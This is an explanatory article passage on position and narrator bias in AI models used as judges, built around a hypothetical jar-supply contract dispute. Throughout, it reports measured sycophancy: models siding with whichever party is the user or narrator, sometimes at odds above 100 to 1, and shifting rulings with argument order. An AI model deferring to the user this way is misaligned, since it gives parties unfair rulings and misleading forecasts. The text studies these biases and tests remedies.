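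A flip rate of 57.8% would need *q* to be about 0.7 or 0.3, but then about five in six flips would favour the same slot. GPT-5-nano's 67 flips split 35 to 32. The model may follow the first slot in some disputes and the second in others or, more simply, its rulings may be close to coin tosses. Coin tosses would produce flips in half of all pairs on average, and at least 67 flips in 116 pairs about 6% of the time. The model's steadiness without arguments, 72%, is also not far above what coin tosses would give. Under either explanation, the rulings are unstable but don't favour one slot overall.

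### When the other side's evidence comes last

*Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) tested the order of evidence in Chinese civil cases, including disputes over sales contracts, leases and unpaid wages. These cases are closer to the jar dispute than the appeals are. The experiment used cases in which both sides had filed evidence, and it grouped the evidence by party. One version put the plaintiff's evidence last, and the other put the defendant's last. Each of six models first worked out the facts from the evidence and then ruled on the plaintiff's claims.

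The paper reports a bias towards whichever party's evidence comes last. When the defendant's evidence moved to the end, the share of cases in which the models rejected all the plaintiff's claims rose from 6.0% to 8.8% on average.

Almost all of that rise comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which predicted a total loss for the plaintiff in 1.84% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last and 18.40% when the defendant's came last. These percentages are consistent with 6 and 60 losses in a sample of 326 cases. The average change across the other five models was less than a tenth of a percentage point, and GPT-4o's rate fell slightly, from 29.75% to 28.83%.

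Evidence for the bias is somewhat more consistent across models when the outcome is a complete win for the plaintiff. Four of the six models predicted more of these wins when the plaintiff's evidence came last, by 1 to 5 points, while the other two predicted fewer.

These figures are totals, not matched pairs, so they can hide changes in individual cases. GPT-4o's losses barely changed, but its rulings may have flipped in many cases in both directions. The experiment also doesn't measure how much rulings vary when the same case is run again in the same order.

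Unlike the hard appeals, these cases have real outcomes that are useful for comparison. The courts rejected every claim in 17.18% of the cases. Claude 3.5 came close to that figure when the defendant's evidence came last, but rejected far too few claims when it came first. Putting the defendant's evidence last also raised Claude 3.5's accuracy from about 40% to about 50%, and GPT-4o's from 42% to 49%. This may be because written judgments tend to set out the plaintiff's case first and the models had learned to expect that order. If so, some of the changes in their rulings may come from confusion at an unfamiliar order rather than a preference for the party heard last.

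In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, changing the order of the evidence lowered the total score of the simulated judgments to 5.09. This suggests that order affects the quality of a judgment as well as who wins, but the score doesn't show which party gained.

### From first place to second

Order tests of AI judges began outside law. Zheng and colleagues reported an early one in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They had GPT-3.5 answer each question in a set twice, then showed three models each pair of answers in both orders and asked which was better. The answers were so similar that even people sometimes couldn't tell them apart, so this tested close cases, much like the split appeals.

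GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65.0% of the comparisons, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. All three favoured the answer listed first. Claude-v1 chose whichever answer was listed first both times in 75.0% of comparisons, and never chose whichever was listed second both times.

Part of Claude-v1's preference for the first answer came from the labels. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the answers, which had been called "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", the model's preference for the first dropped to 11.2% and its preference for the second rose to 28.7%. The name "Assistant A" had influenced the model at least as much as the position had. The same could happen in a legal prompt that calls the sides "Party A" and "Party B" and assigns those letters by position. Reversing the order would then also swap the parties' letters, so a tester couldn't tell which change affected the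 ruling.

Having to name a winner probably makes flips more common in legal rulings. The judges in these comparisons could declare a tie, and did so every time the two answers were identical. A model ruling on a legal dispute has to pick a party even when it might otherwise call a tie, and perhaps does so based only on the order in which the parties are listed.

The early finding that models favour the first position does not hold in general. In Suttle and Lillis's results, most of the clear leans favour the second party, and recent work on other tasks includes at least one strong example of the same preference. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare summaries in both orders. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 908 comparisons gave an order-dependent result. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. The same model also leaned towards the second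 party in the appeals, where the flips split 23 to 2 and 24 to 3.

GPT-4o-mini's results show why relying on such agreement is risky. *BayesJudge* found that the model favoured whichever summary came second both times in 273 comparisons, and whichever came first in 27. Yet in Yagubyan's experiment, the same model leaned towards the first answer. A model's lean can therefore depend on what it is judging or how the prompt is worded, so it isn't safe to assume that a lean found with chatbot answers applies to contract disputes.

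Newer models have replaced most of those Suttle and Lillis tested, and as of October 2026 no one seems to have published a test of whether reversing the order of the parties changes the newer models' legal rulings. The nearest results are mixed. In *BayesJudge*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent results, far fewer than Haiku, with 68 going to the second summary and 38 to the first. The paper calls the model's dependence on position negligible, but a split this uneven is unlikely to be chance if the comparisons are independent.

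In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), models compared an answer that displayed citations with one that did not. For GPT-5.5, the cited answer's win rate differed by 2.7 points between the two orders, which is small compared with Haiku's 18 points in the appeals, though the tasks were very different. The judges with the largest gaps in that study also compared two identical plain-text answers, and they called a tie every time. Their order effect appeared only when one answer had citations and the other didn't. A tester who gave a judge model identical arguments for Birch and Alder could therefore find no order effect and miss one that appears when one side cites a precedent.

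Order tests also require two runs per case instead of one. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) investigates whether a model's internal activations during one run can predict that its ruling would flip in the other order, which would make the second run unnecessary. This requires access to the model's internals, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't give to outside testers, so testers still have to run both versions on those companies' models.

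## What happens when the other party tells the story

Changing the narrator usually changes the text of the case, while reversing the order of two arguments leaves the text of both intact. If Alder Foods, rather than Birch Glass, describes the jar dispute, Alder chooses different facts and words, and may also be the one asking for the ruling. Any of these changes could affect who wins, and experiments on narrators don't all vary the same ones.

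### Three ways of hearing from one side

Suppose Birch's manager pastes both companies' accounts of the dispute into a chatbot, mentions that she works for Birch, and asks who should win. The model has the same facts it would have if Alder were asking, but it may side with Birch because Birch is asking. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them.

Suppose she leaves out Alder's account and tells the story herself: "We warned them, and their buyer told us a short delay would be fine." If the model rules for Birch, it may be deferring to her, or it may be missing facts. If Alder phoned the next day to say that it needed the jars on time, she might not mention the call, and a ruling for Birch would then be reasonable given what the model was told. Her manner can also affect the ruling. Readers may trust a narrator who admits a mistake and doubt one who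 protests too much, and a model trained on human writing may do the same.

In the third situation, a clerk with no stake in the outcome submits a summary that tells the story from Birch's point of view: "Birch Glass was twelve days from its deadline when a furnace failed." The AI has no party to flatter, but the summary can still leave out Alder's phone call. It also gives Birch's reasons for everything and mentions Alder only as the company that wouldn't pay.

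The table shows what could explain a change of winner in each situation, and in a fourth that is easy to confuse with them.

| What changes between the two versions | Deference to the user | Missing facts | Credibility cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which party is the user, with both accounts always shown | Yes | No | Few |
| Which party tells the story, alone and in the first person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
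| Which party a third-person account follows | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| "I" becomes "the main person", with the same party at the centre | Possibly | Only if the rewrite drops something | Yes |

The story in the last row still follows the same party, so it isn't a narrator reversal. The table includes it because a large experiment on narration used it, and the results are easy to mistake for evidence about changing sides.

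### When the model knows who is asking

The cleanest evidence about users comes from the 60 disputes written by Christian and Mazor, because every prompt contained both parties' accounts. The disputes fall into 15 categories and include quarrels over loans, inheritance, shared property and child custody. In each prompt, Christian and Mazor labelled one account "my side" and the other "their side", and asked which side the model would take if it had to choose. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1.

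Christian and Mazor measured how strongly each model supported a side, in logits, rather than counting changed answers. They required a one-word answer and compared the probabilities of "You" and "Them". This detects a shift in support even when the answer stays the same. The logit of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero means even odds, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so one logit is a 73% chance and two logits are 88%.

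Making a party the user, instead of its opponent, raised Qwen's support for that party by an average of 16.10 logits and GPT-4.1's by an average of 9.34.

Suppose that a model prefers Birch's case by *m* logits when it doesn't know who is asking, and that being the user adds *d* logits of support for either party. Support for Birch is then *m* + *d* when Birch asks and *m* − *d* when Alder asks. The difference is 2*d*, so *d* is 4.67 for GPT-4.1 and 8.05 for Qwen. In an evenly balanced dispute, where *m* = 0, GPT-4.1 would side with the user at odds of about 107 to 1, or 99% of the time, and Qwen at about 3,100 to 1.

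The winner depends on who asks whenever *m* is between −*d* and *d*. GPT-4.1's ruling would therefore depend on the user unless it preferred one side by more than 107 to 1, and few hard cases are likely to be that clear.

These odds look less extraordinary beside another result from the same experiments. Christian and Mazor also gave the models yes-or-no decisions about individuals, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the person's race and gender. Adding those details moved GPT-4.1's answer by an average of 3.85 logits in one direction or the other, not far below 4.67. GPT-4.1's one-word answers seem to swing by several logits for many reasons. In Qwen, the same details moved the answer by only 1.34 logits, so the effect of the user stands out much more.

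Qwen leaned towards the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 leaned against the user in a minority of them. GPT-4.1's standard error of 1.02 implies a standard deviation of about 7.9 logits across disputes, and if the spread is roughly bell-shaped, about seven of the 60 would fall below zero. A company relying on GPT-4.1 could therefore lose some disputes because it was the one asking. Christian and Mazor argue that a bias in favour of one user doesn't make up for a bias against another.

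Random variation between identical calls probably explains little of this, because Christian and Mazor averaged GPT-4.1's probabilities over 50 calls for each prompt. They also averaged over the two orders of the accounts. A preference for the answer word "You" is a bigger concern, but it can't be the whole explanation for GPT-4.1's results, because the model favoured "Them" in some disputes, and did so on average when the prompt told it not to be sycophantic.

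### Each narrator heard alone

A second test changes the narrator. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict they were in and strangers vote on whether they behaved badly. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the writer and had GPT-4o retell each one from the other party's point of view. They showed 11 models the original and the retelling separately and allowed only two answers: the narrator is at fault or is not.

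In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the retelling, the mother asks whether she was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid during an argument about birth control. GPT-4o found neither at fault, while Google's Gemini blamed only the mother.

On average, the models cleared both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, and 40% for GPT-4o. The seven open models ranged from 49% to 68%, with Llama-3-8B the highest.

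A low rate doesn't necessarily mean a model is consistent, because the score counts only pairs in which the model clears both narrators. Blaming both is just as inconsistent. A model that ruled by coin toss would clear both narrators in 25% of pairs, a lower rate than GPT-4o's, and blame both in another 25%. A model that cleared narrators at random 39% of the time would score 15%, the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but would blame both in about 37% of pairs.

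A model that blamed everyone would get a perfect score of zero. When Cheng and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B to reduce sycophancy, two of the retrained versions also scored 0.00, but both had failed to give either permitted answer to most prompts.

A party-swap test needs both counts, given here as shares of all pairs. If *a*, the share in which both narrators win, is fixed at 15%, the test's result depends almost entirely on *b*, which is missing.

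| Both narrators cleared (*a*) | Both narrators blamed (*b*) | Flip rate | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2% | 17% | 13 points towards the narrator |
| 15% | 15% | 30% | None |
| 15% | 37% | 52% | 22 points against the narrator |

A model that clears both narrators in more than half the pairs must favour the narrator, even if we don't know how often it blames both. For example, a model that clears both in 68% of pairs can blame both in at most the other 32%, so it leans towards narrators by at least 36 points. In general, the lean is at least 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the share of pairs in which the model clears both. Six of the 11 models cleared both in more than half the pairs, so those six favour the narrator. For the other five, which include all four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the published score doesn't show which way they lean.

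### Flattery or a one-sided file

A model that clearly sides with narrators may not be deferring to them. Each prompt contains only one party's story, and people tell stories that make themselves look reasonable. A human judge who heard only the daughter's story, then forgot it and heard only the mother's, might also sympathise with both.

The retelling can also change the facts. In one original story, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks at a sports bar without making dinner. In the mother's version, she went out for a "much-needed night" with her coworkers. The coworkers and the need for a break help her case, and nothing in the excerpts suggests that the teenager mentioned either. The prose style also differs, because people wrote the originals and GPT-4o wrote the retellings.

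In a further test that helps separate flattery from slant, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that no narrator was asking about their own behaviour. If models cleared people mainly because they were the users, the rate at which they cleared them should have dropped sharply. It went from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o, 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B, and 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B.

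Most of the effect therefore remained without the word "I", which suggests that the content of the stories mattered more than who was asking. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model might still guess that the main character is the user. On other questions in the benchmark, some models still answered with "you" when the prompt was written in the third person. But this result is fairly consistent with Christian and Mazor's. Knowing who the user is can change a model's judgment a lot when it has both accounts, and a one-sided account can have a similar effect when nobody claims to be the user.

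### The same model in an app and through an API

The models in that test date from 2025 or earlier. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test in spring 2026 with newer models and 1,000 of the pairs. They sent each pair once through the API, which lets a program send prompts straight to a model, and three times through the ordinary consumer app or website, always in a new conversation.

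| Developer | 2025 model, developer access | 2026 model, API | 2026 model, consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash: 15% | Gemini 3 Flash: 11% | 21% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 15% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 22% | 38% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 22% | ChatGPT-5.3: 20% | 45% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3: 65% | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 82% | 43% |

Each percentage is the share of pairs in which the model cleared both narrators. The first column comes from Cheng and colleagues and the other two from Klem and Peters. Newer models were not consistently better. The rate fell a little for Google and rose for Anthropic and DeepSeek, although the models differ in size and purpose as well as age.

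The difference between API and app results is larger than most of those changes. ChatGPT cleared both narrators more than twice as often in the app as through the API, and Claude and Gemini also cleared both much more often in the app. DeepSeek cleared both barely half as often in the app.

Random variation can't explain gaps this large. In the app, 91.4% of pairs got the same classification in all three runs, so two runs on the same pair would disagree about 5.7% of the time (two-thirds of the remaining 8.6%). Klem and Peters also tried the API at temperature zero for every model that allowed it and reached the same conclusions.

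Companies add hidden instructions, safety filters and other features to their apps, and the experiment can't show which of these caused the difference. Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's lower rate in the app may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. That is hard to reconcile with the 82% rate from the same company's API. An instruction in the app seems at least as likely an explanation.

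Testers should run the swap on the product people will use. According to a review cited by Klem and Peters, 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy tested models mainly through APIs. A law firm that checked Claude through the API and then let its staff use the app would have tested something noticeably different from what the staff used. Apps also change without much warning. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default on 5 May, midway through data collection, and the researchers had to reconfigure their software to select the old model.

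DeepSeek's API rate of 82% implies a lean of at least 65 points towards the narrator. The other rates in the 2026 columns are below 50%, so the direction of the lean again depends on how often the models blamed both narrators. Klem and Peters report only the pairs in which both narrators won, but they have published all the responses, so the pairs in which both narrators lost would be easy to count.

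### Why models defer in the first place

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. The model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Instruction tuning then trains it on example questions with good answers, and preference training rewards the kind of response that people or other models rate higher.

Many researchers have blamed the last stage of training, and some evidence supports this. In three collections of preference data, Cheng and colleagues found that 38% of the preferred responses to requests for advice validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the rejected ones. A model trained on those choices would learn to validate users' feelings slightly more often.

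But models may already have most of the habit before preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage, using three measures of sycophancy. In all nine comparisons, the model already had at least 85% of its final score after instruction tuning. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. On the measure taken from ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B went from 53% before instruction tuning to 84% after it, and finished at 87%.

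That measure covers behaviours such as validating the user and avoiding direct guidance. It leaves out the paired posts, so it shows how a model becomes soft on users, not how it comes to favour whichever party is speaking. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the example answers used in instruction tuning often come from larger chatbots that have already had preference training, so preferences could still be getting in indirectly. Even so, someone who builds a judge model by instruction-tuning an open model without preference training shouldn't assume it will be neutral towards its users.

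### A new voice for the same protagonist

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used far more disputes, 2,939 posts from the same Reddit forum, but never rewrote a post from the other party's side. Four models decided whether the fault lay with the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or whether they needed more information. Rewrites that changed the point of view altered 24.3% of the verdicts, compared with 7.5% for small edits such as a different time of day.

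They compare these figures with a "noise floor" of 8.3%, and conclude that the small edits had no more effect than chance. The 8.3% is the share of posts on which three identical runs didn't all agree, whereas the flip rate compares one new run with the most common verdict of those three. If the edits had no effect, the flip rate would be roughly 3% to 5.5%, about a third to two-thirds of the noise floor. So the small edits probably did change a few verdicts. The 24.3% is far above both noise estimates, and the rate for individual models ranges from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5-72B.

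It's less clear that point of view caused the verdicts to change. One kind of rewrite turned the narrator into "the main person" and changed 27.3% of verdicts. The other kept the narrator as "I", removed the Reddit slang, and ended with a question like "Am I at fault?", and it changed 21.3%. The original posts were already in the first person, so this second rewrite hardly changed the point of view. Moving to the third person seems to have added only about six percentage points to the effect of the cleaner language and the new question.

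The instructions changed too. For the original posts, the models had to say whether the author was "the asshole", using the forum's own abbreviations. For the rewrites, they had to say who was at fault or in the wrong. Elsewhere in the same paper, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that, on posts with no rewriting, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to a different part of the prompt changed 22.5%. The new labels could easily have had an effect of that size. Comparing the two rewrites directly, with the same question and labels, would give a better estimate of the effect of the narrator's voice.

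After the point-of-view rewrites, models blamed one person less often and blamed everyone or no one more often. Many of these changes would not alter who wins a lawsuit. In 45% of the 5,640 changed verdicts, whether the narrator was blamed did not change. The other 55%, about 13% of all the rewritten posts, switched the narrator between blamed and not blamed. That 13% is the figure to compare with a flip rate in a legal test. These switches were not strongly one-sided, with 1,852 going against the narrator and 1,254 in the narrator's favour.

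One of the rewritten posts is close to a legal dispute. The narrator's ex had given them an old gaming chair and, after the break-up, told them to keep it. The third-person version printed in the paper still has the ex telling the main person to keep the chair, but leaves out that this was after the break-up. A court deciding whether the chair was a gift or a loan would want to know when the ex said it.

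### Sounding guilty and sounding innocent

The same experiment gives some direct evidence on credibility cues. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added single sentences in which narrators commented on their own behaviour. Adding "I don't think I did anything wrong here" raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 1.9 points, although it should have helped the narrator if models simply agreed with whoever was speaking. Adding a sentence reporting that most people thought the narrator had overreacted raised that share by 4.3 points.

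In one post, a man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea, which made her anxious. When he ended by asking whether he had done anything wrong, three of the four models blamed nobody. When he described the same events but ended by insisting that he had done nothing wrong, three of the four blamed him.

These are small average effects, and some of the added sentences change more than the tone. "They've done this kind of thing before" is a claim about the other party's past conduct. If Alder said it about Birch's deliveries, a judge might properly take it into account, so a tester can't treat a changed ruling as an error. The sentence in which a party merely declares itself innocent is a better test for a legal dispute, because every litigant believes it and it proves nothing.

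The task given to the model matters more than any of these sentences. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent a post with no instruction to judge it, the share of responses that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21.0% gave no verdict. (Another model classified the verdict in each free-form response, and it found "no verdict" more often than human readers did.) A manager who mentions the late jars to a chatbot in passing may therefore get a much more favorable answer than one who asks it to rule on the claim, even if both tell the same story.

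### From quarrels to contract claims

Most of these experiments are about whether somebody behaved badly, and sometimes neither person did. A mother may be entitled to a night out even if her child is reasonably annoyed about dinner. Clearing both of them is a contradiction only if one of them must have been in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues reduce this problem by starting from posts whose writers the forum had cleared, but a model given opposite sides of a family argument still isn't answering exactly the same question each time.

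A contract claim must have a winner. Birch and Alder may both have behaved decently, but Alder either owes $30,000 or doesn't. A model that judges both parties to a quarrel leniently might still name the same winner when it has to decide whether an email extended a delivery date. Many of the changes in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment were to verdicts of "everyone" or "no one", which aren't available in a contract claim. The rates from Reddit are therefore poor estimates of how often a contract ruling would flip, and they could be too high or too low.

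The evidence in a contract case is also different because much of it is in writing, and the date on an email is the same whoever describes it. That should leave less room for a narrator's tone or choice of facts to affect the ruling, particularly if the prompt includes the documents. Written evidence helps less when the meaning of a document is in dispute. The email from Alder's buyer reads as a promise in one account and as politeness in the other. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva list legal narratives among the areas that still need testing.

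Christian and Mazor's experiment is the better guide to how AI would rule in a tribunal, despite its two old models and mixture of everyday topics. The models must choose between two parties and are shown both accounts, which a court's file would normally contain. The Reddit pairs are closer to what happens before a case starts, when one company asks a chatbot about its chances or uses a forecasting tool such as the AAA-ICDR's Resolution Simulator. If Birch and Alder each enter their own version at that stage, both may be told they will probably win and then refuse to settle.

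A tester can separate the causes in the jar dispute by running six prompts. Two each contain only one company's first-person account and name that company as the user. Two contain both accounts, with Birch named as the user in one and Alder in the other. The last two each contain one account, rewritten in the third person, and come from a neutral clerk. The question and the permitted answers are the same in all six.

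If the model rules for whoever tells the story in the first pair of prompts but picks the same winner in both prompts of the second pair, the likely cause is what each account left out. If it rules for the user even when both accounts are present, it is deferring to the user. If it also rules for the protagonist in the clerk's version, the slant remains even without the user.

In the four one-sided prompts, the best answer may be that nobody should rule before hearing from the other company. A tester who permits only "Birch Glass" or "Alder Foods" won't learn whether the model would have given that answer. It's worth running the prompts again with that answer allowed and counting how often the model gives it for each narrator.

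## Reducing the effect of order and narrator on a ruling

Telling a judge model not to rule for whoever is asking has a poor record as a remedy, though it is the obvious one to try and adds only one sentence to the prompt.

### Telling the model to be impartial

Christian and Mazor tried three such sentences on their 60 disputes. In one, they told the model not to be sycophantic or "biased in my favor just because I'm the one asking". In another, they told it to ignore that one party was the user, and in the third they asked it to answer as if it didn't know which party was the user.

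None of these instructions did much for Qwen, which still supported a party by more than 11 extra logits when that party was the user. Asking GPT-4.1 to ignore the user's identity, or to answer as if it didn't know it, reduced the gap from 9.34 logits to between 2.5 and 6.6. In a balanced dispute, a gap of 2.5 logits still gives the user a 78% chance of winning, and a gap of 6.6 gives 96%. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic overcorrected, moving the gap to −5.94 logits, so the user would win a balanced dispute about 5% of the time. If Birch's manager added that instruction to be fair, the model would probably rule for Alder.

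Christian and Mazor found a similar problem in their yes-or-no decisions about individuals. Instructions to disregard race and gender mostly reduced the average favouritism towards particular groups, but they also moved individual answers further from the model's answers when those details were absent. For GPT-4.1, the average distance rose from 3.85 logits to between 4.64 and 9.24, depending on the wording. An instruction to ignore the order of the parties could likewise reduce a model's lean but raise its flip rate. A tester who adds one should rerun the reversals and score both the lean and the flip rate.

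### Asking a copy that doesn't know who the user is

A blinded copy is a fresh run of the same model that is not told which party is the user. Christian and Mazor sent each dispute to a blinded copy, with the parties identified only by random letters. They then showed the copy's answer to the original model, which had been told who the user was and gave the final ruling.

GPT-4.1 followed the copy in 79% of cases: 83% when the copy sided with the user and 76% when it didn't. Qwen followed it in 85% of cases overall, although its two separate rates are given as 94% and 89%. (An overall rate has to fall between the rates for its two parts, so those three figures can't all describe the same runs.)

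Christian and Mazor take the difference as a sign that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic. That can explain only part of the overriding, because GPT-4.1 also rejected 17% of the copy's answers that favoured the user. If the copy sided with the user in half the disputes, GPT-4.1 would rule for the user in 0.5 × 0.83 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 53.5% of them, a small bias compared with the one it started with.

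The copy's answer can be the ruling, with no veto for the informed model. The user's identity then can't affect the ruling, and the dispute needs only one call to the model instead of two. Removing the identity is harder. The models rarely called a copy of themselves in these disputes when they had the option, and when they did, they often left out information the copy needed. In the decisions about individuals, GPT-4.1, when told to ignore gender, still left gendered pronouns in a third of the prompts it wrote for its copy. A program that fills in a template removes identity more reliably, but a person has to rewrite sentences like "we warned them" by hand.

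Blinding has limits even when the redaction is perfect. The copy still reads one account before the other, a problem Christian and Mazor left for future work. If Birch is the only party that has given an account, the copy has no more information about Alder's phone call than the original model had.

Settling the verdict before writing the reply also helps a tool that advises one party. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) tested models as recent as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 on posts from the same Reddit forum. Asking models to be more receptive, meaning to engage thoughtfully with the user's view while remaining willing to disagree, could also make them defer more. Anchoring the models to their own independent judgment before they replied made the replies much more receptive and preserved that independence. A forecasting tool could likewise decide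 the claim blind, then explain the result to Birch.

### Accepting only a ruling that survives both orders

Redaction can't hide the order of the accounts, because one has to come first. The usual remedy is to run both orders and accept a ruling only if the same party wins both times. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) credits this method to Zheng and colleagues' work on chatbot answers. If the two verdicts conflict, the comparison counts as a tie, on the grounds that the judge can't confidently tell the answers apart.

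A tie does no harm when ranking chatbots, because each chatbot can take half a point and the ranking comes from the total over many comparisons. But in the jar dispute, Alder owes either $30,000 or nothing. If a court declares a tie and does nothing, Alder keeps the money and so wins. If the court orders Alder to pay $15,000, both companies get a result that their contract doesn't provide for.

The two-order rule makes the clerk's choice irrelevant, since the model reads both versions whichever company the clerk lists first. The rule requires a second call per case and leaves some cases undecided. On disputes as hard as the appeals, about 11 in 100 cases would be undecided for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 22 in 100 for Claude Haiku 4.5. An operator who can read a model's internal activations might be able to skip some of the second calls. For all four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?*, those activations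 predicted flips better than the other signals combined.

A ruling that stays the same in both orders can still be arbitrary. A judge that tosses a coin gives the same ruling in both orders half the time, and one that always favours sellers does so every time. Adding more versions makes the rule stricter but doesn't solve this. If a model names Birch 90% of the time in each of the eight versions of the jar dispute, Birch wins all eight only 43% of the time, so requiring unanimity would reject most of these rulings because of noise.

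Two runs also produce two sets of reasons, which can differ even when the ruling is the same. For example, both runs might rule for Birch, one because the email was a promise and the other because Alder waited 20 days to object. According to Suttle and Lillis, a fair hearing includes the right to a reasoned decision that addresses the parties' arguments, so someone should read both opinions before the court publishes either.

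### Deciding a case that flips

Suppose the judge model names Birch as the winner 70% of the time when Birch comes first and 40% of the time when Alder comes first. In one test, it names Birch in the first version and Alder in the second, and Birch has the burden of proof in both. There are at least three ways to decide the winner.

| Fallback | Result in the jar dispute | Effect over many flips |
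|---|---|---|
| Send the case to a person | Whatever that person decides | Depends on the people |
| Apply the burden of proof | Alder wins and keeps the $30,000 | Every flip goes against the party with the burden |
| Average the two probabilities | Birch wins, at 55% | No built-in advantage for either party |

Sending flips to a person puts human time into the closest cases, and in England and Wales a judge has to decide the outcome anyway. But people are inconsistent too. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 20 graduate students compared chatbot answers in both orders, and their verdicts conflicted in 33.2% of the hard pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, the figure was 25.0% on the full set of hard pairs. Different students judged the two orders, so the human figure includes ordinary disagreement as well as any effect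 of order. A litigant usually gets only one judge, so the outcome can depend both on who the judge is and on the order in which the accounts are read. It would be sensible to give the reviewer the file without either AI ruling, because a reviewer who saw only the draft in which Birch won might approve it, and to choose at random which account comes first.

Applying the burden of proof when a ruling flips takes little work and resembles what courts already do, but a flip doesn't show that the evidence is evenly balanced. Birch had to show that the email extended the date, so Birch would lose because the judge model couldn't settle on an answer. Yet each run may have found the evidence clear, in opposite directions. And if the runs disagree about the law, the burden of persuasion doesn't apply.

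The rule is also lopsided, because Birch has to win both runs and Alder only one. Birch would win 55% of single runs with the order chosen at random, but under the rule its chance falls to 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. If parties with the burden would otherwise win half their disputes, a flip rate of 21.6%, like Haiku's with thinking, would cut that to 39%. A less stable model would cut it further, which would give their opponents a reason to prefer less stable models. A court that adopts the rule anyway should word it as "the party with the burden loses" and not "the defendant wins". Otherwise, Birch would win the flipped case whenever Alder sued first for a declaration, because Birch would then be the defendant.

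Averaging the two probabilities avoids the lopsidedness. The average of 0.7 and 0.4 is 0.55, so Birch wins. But good probabilities are hard to get. In a quarter of cases in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the AI judge reversed its decision when the answers swapped positions, yet was more than 98% confident both times. If a model gives Birch 99% in one order and 2% in the other, the average is 50.5%, so Birch wins, but the half point above 50% is probably meaningless.

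Repeated runs give a better estimate when the model reasons before it answers. With ten runs in each order, Birch would win 11 of the 20 on average. But if the court repeated the whole exercise, Alder would win the majority about 24% of the time, and the runs would split 10–10 about 17% of the time. A tie is always possible with equal numbers of runs in each order, so the court still needs another fallback to break ties.

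### Restating the facts before judgment

Another way to reduce the narrator's effect on a ruling is to give the judge model only a neutral summary of the dispute. The AAA-ICDR's system includes a step of this kind, in which the parties correct the AI's summaries of their cases.

The restatement has to go to a fresh run, where the model hasn't seen the original account. Christian and Mazor tested redaction within a single conversation. They showed the model a full scenario, asked it to remove race and gender, supplied a correct redaction as if the model had written it, and told it to consider only the redacted text. GPT-4.1's answers differed by an average of 7.25 logits from those it gave when it had never seen the race and gender details, compared with 3.85 logits without any correction.

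A summary can also introduce its own slant. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles about abortion (one supportive, one neutral and one opposed). Ma presented each set in all six orders and asked for a neutral overview that fairly represented all sides. The overviews were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, and position explained about 4% to 7% of the variation in that closeness. Measures of shared wording and factual consistency showed no reliable difference. An overview can be closer in meaning to an article without taking its side, so this is evidence of a risk more than of a bias in outcomes.

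Other studies of summaries had similar results. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the source's framing, for instance from positive to neutral, in 14.5% to 16% of summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5%. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) tested 27 models and found that their news summaries often contained more framing (selective emphasis and omission) than summaries by human writers.

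A single verb in a summary can decide a contract case. "Alder's buyer agreed to a short delay" reads as a fluent summary of the email, but the word "agreed" decides the case for Birch. The summary should therefore quote the email in full and leave its meaning to the judge. If both parties correct the summary, they will catch some of these errors. If only Birch has given an account, a neutral tone makes it harder to suspect that the phone call has been left out.

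A restatement can also hide an order effect from the tester. If the summariser favours the account it reads first and the judge model rules on the finished summary, reversing the names in the judge's prompt may change nothing, and the system would then pass the test. The tester has to reverse the accounts before the summariser reads them.

### More reasoning and more judges

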